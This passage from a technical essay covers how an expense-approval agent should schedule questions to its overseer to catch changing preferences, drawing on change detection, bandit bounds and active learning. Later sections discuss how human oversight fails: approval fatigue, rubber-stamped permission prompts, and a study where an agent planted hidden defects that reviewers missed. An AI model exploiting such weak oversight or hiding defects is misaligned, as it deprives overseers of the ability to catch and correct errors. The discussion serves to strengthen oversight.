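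Suppose the thresholds are 3% and 95%, and the manager can answer several questions in a day. After an ordinary approval, the agent waits six days until the probability of a reward change passes 3%, then asks. If the manager approves, the agent goes back to waiting. If the manager refuses, the probability rises to about 23%, and the agent immediately asks about another taxi fare. A second refusal raises it to 73%, and a third to 96%, which passes the upper threshold.

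In world B this rule detects the change after a little under four days on average. Before the change it uses one taxi-fare question about every five days and raises a false alarm about once in 13 years. Random audits with the CUSUM threshold at 6.5 take about a week to detect the change, use one taxi-fare question every two days, and raise a false alarm about taxis every five or six years. The two-threshold rule does better on all three counts because it concentrates questions in periods when a change has become plausible. In the 2011 paper's simulations, the savings over skipping observations at random were also large.

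The advantage depends on having a reasonable hazard rate. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (2012) drops this requirement and limits the fraction of time the detector may observe before a change. *Disorder Detection with Costly Observations* (2020) keeps a prior on the change time, adds a fixed penalty for each noisy observation to the penalty for delay, and works out the best times to observe.

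### The cost of a very good record in a stable world

A designer who can't estimate a hazard rate can still ask what any agent could guarantee. In a bandit problem, an agent with very low regret when nothing changes must rarely try the inferior options, so it will take a long time to notice if one of them improves.

*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) shows that if a policy's regret over T rounds is R when rewards are stable, some change in the rewards will make its regret at least of order T/R. Good policies' regret grows like ln T when rewards are stable. Over a million rounds, ln T is about 14 and T/ln T is about 72,000. The agent can reduce its regret under a change by accepting more regret when rewards are stable, but no policy can keep its regret below order √T, or 1,000 here, when rewards can change.

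In these problems the agent sees the reward of only the option it picks, while at the expense desk it sees no reward unless it asks. The same argument applies with questions in place of tries. If the agent asks few questions, there are long gaps between them, and a change can come at the start of a gap. An agent that asks with probability 1/t at step t has the same weakness, because it asks only about ln T questions over T steps.

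Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, finds the best possible trade-off for a simple family of problems, up to constant factors. One option always pays 1/2 and the others pay 1/2 − g. At some unknown moment, one of the others may rise to 1/2 + g. Rewards have no noise, and the agent knows everything except whether, when and where the improvement will come. With two options and a limit r on regret in the stable world, the lowest achievable regret under a change is of order

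$$g\sqrt{T} + \frac{g^2\,T}{r+g}$$

capped at gT. For a fixed g, the second term is the cost of detection and shrinks like T/(r + 1). The first is a floor of order √T that no r can lower.

Zhang's policy for this family simply checks the worse option with a fixed probability in each round and switches if it has improved. With g = 0.5 and a million rounds, it performs as follows:

| Regret allowed in the stable world | Chance of a check per round | Average wait to notice | Regret after a change, at most |
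|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 50,000 | 50,000 rounds | about 25,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 5,000 | 5,000 rounds | 2,600 |
| 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 rounds | 1,000 |

Raising the allowance beyond 500 doesn't help, because the checks themselves begin to cost more than they save.

The policy works only for this family, since it treats one good reward as proof of a lasting improvement. The lower bound applies much more widely, because an agent that has to cope with harder problems can't do better on these easy ones than an agent built for them. Since the rewards are free of noise, the bound also shows that an agent with a perfectly consistent manager would still need to check, although it would learn more from each answer.

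The interval formula leads to the same square root. If the designer expects one change in T days, h is 1/T and the total loss over the period is √(2cLT). At the expense desk, the loss is about 316 mistakes over 200 days and about 632 over 800 days, with one change expected in each period.

### Spreading a fixed budget of questions

The manager may instead set a query budget, the total number B of questions the agent can ask over T rounds. *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Li, 2025) studies this problem with K options and no states. It limits drift with a variation budget V. Each round counts the largest change in any option's average reward since the previous round, and the sum of these changes can be at most V. A sudden reversal from 1 to 0, as for taxi fares in world B, uses 1 unit of V.

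Their lower bound comes from an environment that keeps changing by just too little to notice. Divide the T rounds into stretches of length ℓ, and in each stretch make one randomly chosen option better than the rest by ε. The agent needs on the order of K/ε² answers to find the better option, and it has Bℓ/T questions to spend on each stretch. Choose ε so that these two numbers are about equal. The agent then often fails to find the better option and loses on the order of ε per round. Each switch uses ε of the variation budget, so V is about εT/ℓ. Putting these together gives

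$$\varepsilon^2 \approx \frac{KT}{B\ell}, \quad \ell \approx \frac{\varepsilon T}{V} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon^3 \approx \frac{KV}{B}, \qquad \text{regret} \approx \varepsilon T = \frac{K^{1/3}V^{1/3}\,T}{B^{1/3}}$$

If the agent can ask in every round, B equals T and the bound becomes (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3). *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) explains this bound with the same kind of construction. For a million rounds, two options and V = 2, the bound is about 16,000, ignoring constants. With 100,000 questions, it is about 34,000. To halve the bound, the agent needs eight times as many questions. With fixed rewards it would need four times as many, because regret then falls in proportion to 1/√B.

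Li and Li's algorithm, HYQUE, aims to match this bound without knowing V. It works as follows:

1. Divide time into blocks that double in length, starting with b = 2T/B rounds. With 100,000 questions for a million rounds, b is 20.
2. Within each block, start copies of a standard bandit algorithm, UCB1, at random times and with different lifespans. UCB1 picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate of its reward. While a shorter copy is running, it takes over from the longer ones, so the agent regularly gets a fresh look.
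3. Let each copy ask for feedback during the first 1/b of its active rounds. In the rest, pick options at random in the same proportions as before. An option chosen in 20 of 50 rounds with questions gets a 40% chance in each later round.
4. Test the answers for change. If a copy earned much more than earlier optimistic estimates, an option may have improved. If it earned much less than its own estimates, one may have become worse. In either case, discard what the agent has learned and return to the shortest block.
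5. If the agent has fallen well behind an even pace of tB/T questions by round t, ask an extra one.

Steps 2 and 3 keep familiar options under review. Step 5 saves the agent from hoarding its budget when little seems to be happening.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows T and B in advance, that B grows faster than T^(3/4), and that V is at most √B/K. For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, so auditing 1% of claims (10,000) would not be enough.

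A more serious problem is that an error in an earlier proof puts HYQUE's upper bound in doubt. HYQUE takes its random scheduling and much of its analysis from MASTER, the algorithm in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021). In *DARLING* (2026), Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli found the error in MASTER's regret proof, and they believe no one can fix it. The proof conditions on an event that changes the probabilities in the schedule, but keeps using the old ones. Li and Li rely on the same analysis for the rounds with questions.

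MASTER's change tests are also far too insensitive for practical use. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that the tests could not trigger in fewer than about 10¹⁹ episodes. HYQUE appears to have the same problem. With two options, a million rounds and 100,000 answers, its stated threshold for a drop in reward is above 50. Rewards only range from 0 to 1, so its tests could never detect a change in this case.

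The lower bound doesn't depend on any of this, and neither does Rexp3B, Li and Li's simpler algorithm for the case where V is known. Rexp3B cuts time into equal batches. It asks about every choice it makes in the first part of a batch, then repeats randomly chosen picks from that part until the batch ends. It forgets everything when the next batch starts. With the same numbers as before, a batch lasts about 15,000 rounds, and the algorithm asks questions only in the first 1,500. Rexp3B never tries to detect a change, but it matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors because it never relies on an old answer for long.

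### When the drift is gradual

Suppose the manager slowly turns against taxis, so that the share of fares they want refused rises from 0% to 100% over 80 days. If the agent can't tell which fares the manager will object to, approving all of them remains the best simple rule until day 40. On average, the CUSUM total for a complete reversal also starts to climb on day 40. By the earlier rule of thumb, it reaches 6.9 about 25 days later.

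That is three times as long as after a sudden change, but the agent makes about the same number of extra mistakes. By day 65 it has made roughly 390 more than if it had switched on day 40. Just past the halfway point, each answer provides little information, but the wrong rule also causes few extra mistakes, and both grow in the same proportion.

*The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) presents an algorithm for estimating an average that jumps at unknown times, where the loss in each round is the squared error. The number of observations needed to detect a jump of size Δ grows like 1/Δ², so a jump a tenth as large takes 100 times as many. The paper shows that the algorithm can leave the smallest jumps undetected without much extra regret. With S jumps over T rounds, its regret is at most of order (S + 1) ln T, which is close to the best possible.

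Missed changes make later ones harder to detect, which Gafni and colleagues call endogenous confounding. If the manager's approval rate slips from 90% to 70% without an alarm, the agent's record of "normal" answers then includes some from both before and after the drop, so the next drop stands out less. Their agent sees every value without asking, so the problem could be worse for an agent that has to ask for each one.

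Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, tested DAL, a method for sudden changes, on gradual ones. DAL runs an ordinary bandit algorithm, interrupts it at regular intervals to try a fixed set of actions, and restarts it when a detector finds a change in their rewards. They made the reward parameters drift randomly and compared DAL with WeightUCB, which discounts old data and was given the amount of reward variation in advance. When the parameters drifted in the smallest steps, WeightUCB had 3.4 and 7.3 times as much regret as DAL on two types of problem. With large steps, it had less regret than DAL on two of the three types. When drift is slow compared with the noise, the agent loses little by treating the world as stable and restarting occasionally.

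An agent can also ask fewer questions if the boundary between right and wrong answers moves slowly. In *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015), a learner keeps a set of rules that could still be correct and requests a label only for cases where those rules might disagree. If the rule were a £60 limit on client dinners, the learner would ask about dinners near £60 and skip those at £20. As labels come in, fewer rules remain plausible, so the learner asks about a narrower range of cases. The paper bounds the number of mistakes and the number of labels requested.

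The learner starts again after a fixed number of rounds, treating every rule as possible, so it asks about familiar cases too. Without the restarts, it would have the same blind spot as other learners that ask only when uncertain. The analysis assumes that the correct answer can change for only a small share of cases in any one round. World B breaks this assumption because the answer changes for 5% of claims at once.

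### When the change affects only rare cases

Under random audits, the number of mistakes before an alarm doesn't depend on how common the affected cases are. The agent needs about four answers, which takes about 400 claims at a 1% audit rate. But reaching 400 claims takes eight days at 50 taxi fares a day. In a category with one claim a day, it takes more than a year, and the manager may have changed their mind again by then.

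Random audits also don't check a rare category more often when its mistakes are expensive. If each wrong approval cost £10,000, a company would be unlikely to accept 400 of them. The interval formula accounts for this because L is the daily loss in whatever units the designer chooses. For a category with one ordinary claim a day, L is 1 and the agent asks about every 45 days. If each mistake cost as much as 50 ordinary ones, L would be 50 and the agent would ask every 6.3 days, as it does for taxis.

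DAL's theoretical guarantee also depends on rare cases. When the situation varies from round to round, the guarantee holds only if the gaps between changes are long enough to collect answers about the rarest situation. If that situation has probability s, part of the required gap grows like 1/s and another part like 1/s². The 1/s² part allows for the chance that the situation takes much longer than average to appear.

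The affected cases may also be hard to find because they don't form a category the designer thought of. Perhaps the manager now refuses dinners between £40 and £45 a head and approves all the others. Graf and Thuot (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multiple Change Point Identification under Bandit Feedback*, study how many noisy queries it takes to find such jumps in a function that stays fixed over time. If the band covers a share s of the range and the jump has size Δ, finding it takes on the order of

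$$\frac{1}{s\,\Delta^2}$$

queries, so halving the width of the band doubles the cost. Once the agent has found the band, it can locate the edges by repeatedly halving the interval that contains them, and the width matters much less. Because the function is fixed, this is the cost of a single search. An agent facing reward drift would have to repeat the search whenever a new band might have appeared.

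DARLING extends DAL's approach to agents whose actions influence later states. When it has no other information, it probes every combination of state, action and step, because a change could affect only one action in one state. Its guarantee requires that the agent can reach each combination often enough.

A designer can speed up detection by checking more often where a change seems to be under way. DAL normally checks a fixed set of actions in rotation. A variant still checks each one regularly but uses the remaining checks on actions whose recent rewards look most like a change, with a bonus for those where the evidence is still unsettled. Over a million rounds, this cut the average delay for detected changes from 7,482 rounds to 3,288 and reduced regret by 13%. Over 50,000 rounds, it raised the number of detected changes from 5.1 to 6.3 out of 9.3, though regret stayed about the same.

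## How should questions be divided between new and familiar cases, and who should decide?

Suppose the manager agrees to answer ten questions a day, which takes about ten minutes and covers 1% of the claims. If the agent asks only about claims that look new, it will keep paying for taxis in world B. But if it never asks about those claims, it will have to guess when an employee files the company's first claim for a helicopter.

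### What each kind of question can catch

There are six main ways to choose a question:

- A novelty-triggered question goes out when a novelty detector flags the claim.
- An uncertainty-triggered question goes out when the agent isn't confident of the answer.
- A random audit picks any claim by chance.
- A stratified audit divides the claims into types and gives each type a share of the questions. Within a type, it picks claims by chance.
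- A repeated case is a fixed claim that the manager judges again later.
- Scheduled re-asking returns to a type of claim after a set time, or after an event such as the arrival of a new manager.

The table compares how these rules treat taxi fares at ten questions a day, assuming the agent needs four answers to notice a change. The stratified audit gives each of 20 types an equal share of the questions. In the last column, the taxi share rises to 15% on the day the manager turns against taxis.

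| Rule | No change | Covariate shift only (world A) | Reward drift only (world B) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty-triggered | No taxi questions | No taxi questions | Misses the change | Misses the change |
| Uncertainty-triggered | No taxi questions | No taxi questions | Misses the change | Misses the change |
| Random audit | One taxi answer every two days | Three taxi answers every two days | Finds the change in about 8 days | Finds it in about 3 days |
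| Stratified audit | One taxi answer every two days | One taxi answer every two days | Finds the change in about 8 days | Finds it in about 8 days |
| Repeated case | Measures the manager's slips | Measures the slips, whatever the mix of claims | Finds the change if the set includes taxi fares | Same as in world B |
| Re-asking after a set time | Confirms the old rule | Confirms the old rule | Finds the change after the next date | Same as in world B |
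| Re-asking after a known event | No questions without an event | No questions without an event | Finds the change only if the event comes with it | Same as in world B |

Choosing questions by novelty or uncertainty works badly here because the table covers only taxis, which are familiar to the agent. But a novelty detector should flag the helicopter claim immediately, while a random audit has a 1% chance of picking it. The desk therefore needs to ask about both new and familiar cases.

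### Ten questions over twenty types

Taxi fares make up one-twentieth of all claims, so random audits and equal shares check them equally often. The two methods differ much more for rarer types. Suppose parking makes up 0.5% of claims, or five a day. Ten random audits a day produce one answer about parking every 20 days, while equal shares produce one every two days. The agent would get its four answers after about 80 days with random audits and about eight with equal shares.

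Dividing audits equally among claim types works worse than random auditing for common types. If hotel bills make up half of all claims, random audits produce five hotel answers a day, while equal shares produce one every two days. With equal shares, a change in the hotel rule would go unnoticed for eight days instead of less than one, with 500 mistakes each day.

There is a compromise that beats both. Let L_i be the loss per day from an unnoticed change in type i, and q_i the number of questions a day about it. If the agent needs k answers, the change costs about L_i k/q_i. When every type is equally likely to change, the split of B questions that minimizes the total is

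$$q_i = B\,\frac{\sqrt{L_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{L_j}}$$

A type with 100 times as many claims therefore gets ten times as many questions. The formula for the best interval between questions contains the same square root.

Suppose the 20 types are hotels with 500 claims a day, nine types like taxis with 50 each, and ten like parking with five each. The table shows the delay before the agent has four answers, and the mistakes it makes in that time:

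| Type | Random audits | Equal shares | Square-root shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 0.8 days, 400 mistakes | 8 days, 4,000 mistakes | 1.9 days, 970 mistakes |
| Taxis | 8 days, 400 mistakes | 8 days, 400 mistakes | 6.1 days, 310 mistakes |
| Parking | 80 days, 400 mistakes | 8 days, 40 mistakes | 19 days, 97 mistakes |
| Average over all 20 types | 400 mistakes | 400 mistakes | 235 mistakes |

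If some mistakes do more harm than others, L should measure the harm. Parking would get as many questions as hotels if each wrong parking payment did 100 times as much harm as a wrong hotel payment.

Stratified audits work well only if the change fits the types the designer chose. If the manager turned against dinners between £40 and £45 a head, most answers about dinners would still look normal. Choosing a few questions without regard to type is therefore worthwhile.

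### Letting clusters define the types

A clustering algorithm can draw up the types automatically. Ienco, Bifet and colleagues, in *Clustering Based Active Learning for Evolving Data Streams*, use one because changes can happen anywhere among the inputs, including where the classifier is confident. Their method, ACLStream, handles cases in batches of 100:

1. Group the batch into five clusters of similar cases.
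2. Rank the clusters by how mixed the classifier's predictions are, most mixed first.
3. Within each cluster, rank the cases, favouring those that lie near the centre and those the classifier is unsure about.
4. Take the top case from each cluster in turn until the budget runs out.

Ienco and colleagues compared ACLStream with random sampling, a partly random uncertainty strategy and an ensemble method on six data sets. With labels for less than 15% of cases, ACLStream was the most accurate on five of the data sets. On the sixth, it came within 1.5 percentage points of random sampling and the uncertainty strategy. These results are encouraging because *Instance exploitation for learning temporary concepts from sparsely labeled drifting data streams* (2020) notes that small budgets significantly impair all existing strategies of this kind. But the inputs could also change in these streams,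 so the accuracy results don't show how well ACLStream finds reward drift alone.

ACLStream can also miss errors when there are fewer questions than clusters, because it skips the clusters with the most uniform predictions. With labels for 3% of cases, it skips two of the five clusters in each batch. An agent that approves every taxi fare makes perfectly uniform predictions about taxis, so taxi claims would be among the first to be skipped. With ten questions a day and 20 clusters, the designer could avoid this by collecting two days of claims in each batch.

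*Time to Retrain?* introduces CDSeer, a detector built for use at the telecoms company Ericsson. CDSeer clusters the latest 1,000 cases and requests an expert's label for one case per cluster, or at most about 1% of cases. The expert can label a different case from the same cluster if that one is easier to judge. CDSeer then applies the 15 most recent labels to similar cases, trains an "inspector" model on these labeled cases, and raises an alarm when the inspector's predictions start to differ more often from the deployed model's.

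Three of the test streams contained changes in the labelling rule and none in the inputs, as in world B. The comparison is with ECHO, which requests labels for cases where its classifier has low confidence:

| Stream | Method | Labels requested | Changes found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUTER (network failures) | CDSeer | 0.6% | 100% | 71% |
| | ECHO | 48% | 100% | 14% |
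| SEA (artificial) | CDSeer | 0.6% | 80% | 62% |
| | ECHO | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Sine (artificial) | CDSeer | 0.6% | 80% | 48% |
| | ECHO | 0.03% | 50% | 100% |

On Sine, the classifier was uncertain about few cases, so ECHO requested almost no labels and found only half the changes. One of those changes reversed every label. CDSeer found more changes because its label requests didn't depend on the classifier's confidence, though about half of its alarms were false.

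CDSeer also puts less burden on the people who answer. Over a month of ROUTER data, it made 80 requests, each for a batch of labels, compared with 22,459 for ECHO. But its main clustering method needs about ten similar cases to form a cluster in a window of 1,000, so the five parking claims in a day's window would be too few.

### What the agent knows and the overseer doesn't

A fixed schedule doesn't account for what the agent is about to do. If the agent is preparing to pay an unusual £50,000 invoice, it should ask now, even if no question is scheduled. The agent can also work out which answers would change its decision.

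Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turn this into a rule. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model propose several things the user might want, simulates the answer that each would produce, and estimates how much better the agent could then act. It asks only if

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value of acting after the answer}] - \text{cost of asking} > \text{value of acting now}$$

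On a benchmark of simulated cooking tasks, where each user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six points better than an agent that always asked.

At the expense desk, whether the agent should ask a question depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose it is 97% sure that taxis are fine, and asking a question counts as much as making five mistakes. Even a perfect answer would prevent only 0.03 mistakes on average for the current fare, so asking isn't worthwhile for that fare alone. But the answer also applies to the next 300 fares, which the agent will handle in six days. It would prevent about nine mistakes over those fares, so the agent should ask. REVOIR looks only one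 step ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call myopic.

A deeper problem with leaving the timing to the agent is that it estimates the value of a question from its own beliefs. If its model doesn't allow for the manager's rule changing, it will value another taxi question at zero on day 130, just as it did on day 99. REVOIR could fail in the same way if the language model never proposed that the user had changed their mind. The tests didn't cover this, because each simulated user's preferences stayed fixed throughout a task.

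In real use, agents do stop to ask questions, though mostly about the task at hand. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) or clarify vague requests (13%). Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include checking whether an earlier instruction still held.

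### A schedule that the agent can add to

A schedule set by the overseer keeps producing answers even if the agent is certain that nothing has changed. The overseer may also know about events that the agent can't see, such as a budget cut. And people can plan for a schedule, as the Ericsson engineers wanted to do with CDSeer.

The two approaches combine well if the agent can add questions to the schedule but can't cancel any. The designer should keep the two sets of answers apart, because if the agent starts picking out odd-looking taxi fares, refusals may rise even though the manager hasn't changed their mind. *Confidence Decision Trees via Online and Active Learning for Streaming (BIG) Data* (2016) deals with this through a "Split Strategy", which randomly divides the stream into two parts and requests labels by uncertainty in one and at random in the other. The classifier learns from both,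 but only the randomly chosen labels are used to detect change.

At the expense desk, the ten daily questions could work like this:

1. The schedule assigns six to the 20 types by the square-root rule, and picks the claims by chance.
2. It assigns two to claims picked at random from the whole day, in case the change doesn't fit the types.
3. The agent can use two as it likes, for new or uncertain claims, expensive decisions and follow-ups.
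4. When a scheduled answer contradicts the agent's rule, the agent follows up with another randomly chosen claim of the same type. It continues until the running total of evidence falls back to zero or passes the alarm threshold of 6.9.

The follow-ups can count towards detection because the claims are still picked at random. While nothing changes, eight scheduled answers a day with a 10% slip rate produce an average of 0.8 contradictions, so the follow-ups take about one question. That leaves one question a day for the agent's other needs.

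In world B, the first refused taxi fare comes up after a little over two days. If the manager answers the follow-ups straight away, the alarm sounds after about two and a half days on average, by which time the agent has wrongly paid about 130 fares. With random audits alone, the alarm takes eight days, and the agent wrongly pays 400 fares before it sounds. A change in the parking rule takes about nine days to find instead of 80. Across all 20 types, a false alarm occurs about once every three years.

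These figures assume that the manager's slips are independent. A manager in a bad mood might refuse four taxi fares in a row, so it would be sensible to confirm the new rule the next day. The overseer can also use some of the six scheduled questions for repeated cases, to track how often the manager slips. When a new manager arrives, asking one question about each type uses two days' budget.

*Active learning for data streams* (2023) surveys methods that vary the number of questions in a similar way. In one, the labelling rate rises after a detected change, falls below normal for a while, and then returns to normal.

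### People tire of answering

All of this depends on people answering carefully, and they may stop reading the questions when the answer is nearly always yes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless. But in a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

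Anthropic used the study to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity as well as Anthropic identifies approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

We can estimate what this would do to the expense desk. Suppose the manager reads only some of the questions properly and clicks "approve" on the rest. Even if the designer knows the share that the manager reads, each answer carries much less evidence about taxis:

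| Share of questions the manager reads | Nats per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.76 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 10 |
| 17% | 0.21 | 33 |
| 5% | 0.06 | 116 |

Ten questions that the manager reads provide about 18 nats of evidence. A hundred questions of which the manager reads 5% provide about six, so asking ten times as often would yield a third as much.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer whose reliability falls after a certain number of reviews. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending 64% of an agent's actions to the reviewer let 42% of the dangerous actions through, while sending every action let 57% through. Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows only that more oversight *could* make a system less safe.

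The best remedy is to ask fewer questions and make each one worth reading. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them and 3% of permission requests, so they evidently read plans more critically. The expense agent could ask the manager to choose between "approve" and "refuse", with neither preselected. The overseer could also occasionally include a claim with an obvious answer, to check that the manager is reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks, not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits from an approval, and auditing the quality of oversight afterwards.

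Designers should also be careful about treating routine approvals as feedback. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that the software practitioners it studied clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. An agent that learned from such clicks would become more confident in its old rule without real evidence for it.

### Asking can change the answer

Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, give the example of someone who watches driving scenes and says how their own car should behave. In one scene another car cuts in, and the person chooses to slow down and let it. This may annoy them, so in a similar scene later they choose to block the other car. A method that assumes fixed preferences would treat the second answer as noise. Basu and colleagues instead ask questions in linked sequences and learn how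 each scene affects the next choice. In simulations, this recovered both the preferences and how they changed.

At the expense desk, a run of taxi questions might make the manager notice how much the company spends on taxis. If they then decided to refuse taxis, they might have a good reason to change the rule, or the decision might be a passing reaction. Mixing the types of question and varying their order would reduce this effect, and the overseer could check whether any of it remains by comparing the first answers of each day with later ones.

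Reviewing work can also help people find out what they want. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use an agent that browses the web. The participants' idea of a correct result was often subjective and changed as they worked. Having the agent ask fewer questions doesn't solve this problem, because an agent that never asks would keep following the user's earlier idea.

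### Audits look wasteful while nothing changes

If the manager never changes their mind, most of the audits will only confirm what the agent already believes, so their value depends on how likely a change is. In the design above, the agent asks about half a question a day about taxis, or 98 questions in 200 days. If each question is as bad as five mistakes, the audits are as bad as 490 mistakes. If the manager changes their mind halfway through and nobody notices, the agent makes 5,000 mistakes. The audits are therefore worthwhile if the chance of a change in that period is more than about 10%.

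For rules that change less often, the designer should ask less often. The audits have some value even in a stable world, because they give the company a current estimate of how often the agent is wrong.

### Will users correct the agent anyway?

If people reliably noticed and corrected mistakes, the agent could ask much less. REVOIR, which takes such corrections into account, asked fewer questions on a set of ambiguous queries when simulated users could correct its answers. The total number of questions and corrections also fell. But the simulated users knew what they wanted and checked every answer.

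Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it more often than new users did (in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5%), even though they were also more likely to let it run without approving each action (in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20%). Anthropic concludes that people can oversee an agent well without approving every action, and advises against rules that would require such approval.

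Only 5% of the interruptions were to change the requirements, however. If that share is the same for new and experienced users, such interruptions occur in between one in 400 and one in 220 turns. We can't infer from this how often people's wishes changed, because users can also mention a change in their next message or fail to notice that the agent is following an old instruction.

People often miss mistakes that nothing draws attention to. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The groups were small, but the results suggest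 that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly. In world B, a wrongly paid taxi fare looks just like a correctly paid one, so the manager has no visible failure to prompt even brief care.

Better displays may not be enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that helped people find errors faster, but it didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident in the answers whose errors they missed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) studied 695 reported incidents and found that what people could see, stop or undo depended on how the agent was deployed as well as on the model. In some cases, people had stopped supervising while the system was still working as expected.

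A company can measure how far to rely on corrections by comparing them with its audits. If the audits suggest that the agent wrongly paid 300 taxi fares last week, and employees or managers reported three, people are catching about one mistake in 100. The designer can then decide how many questions the agent can safely drop.
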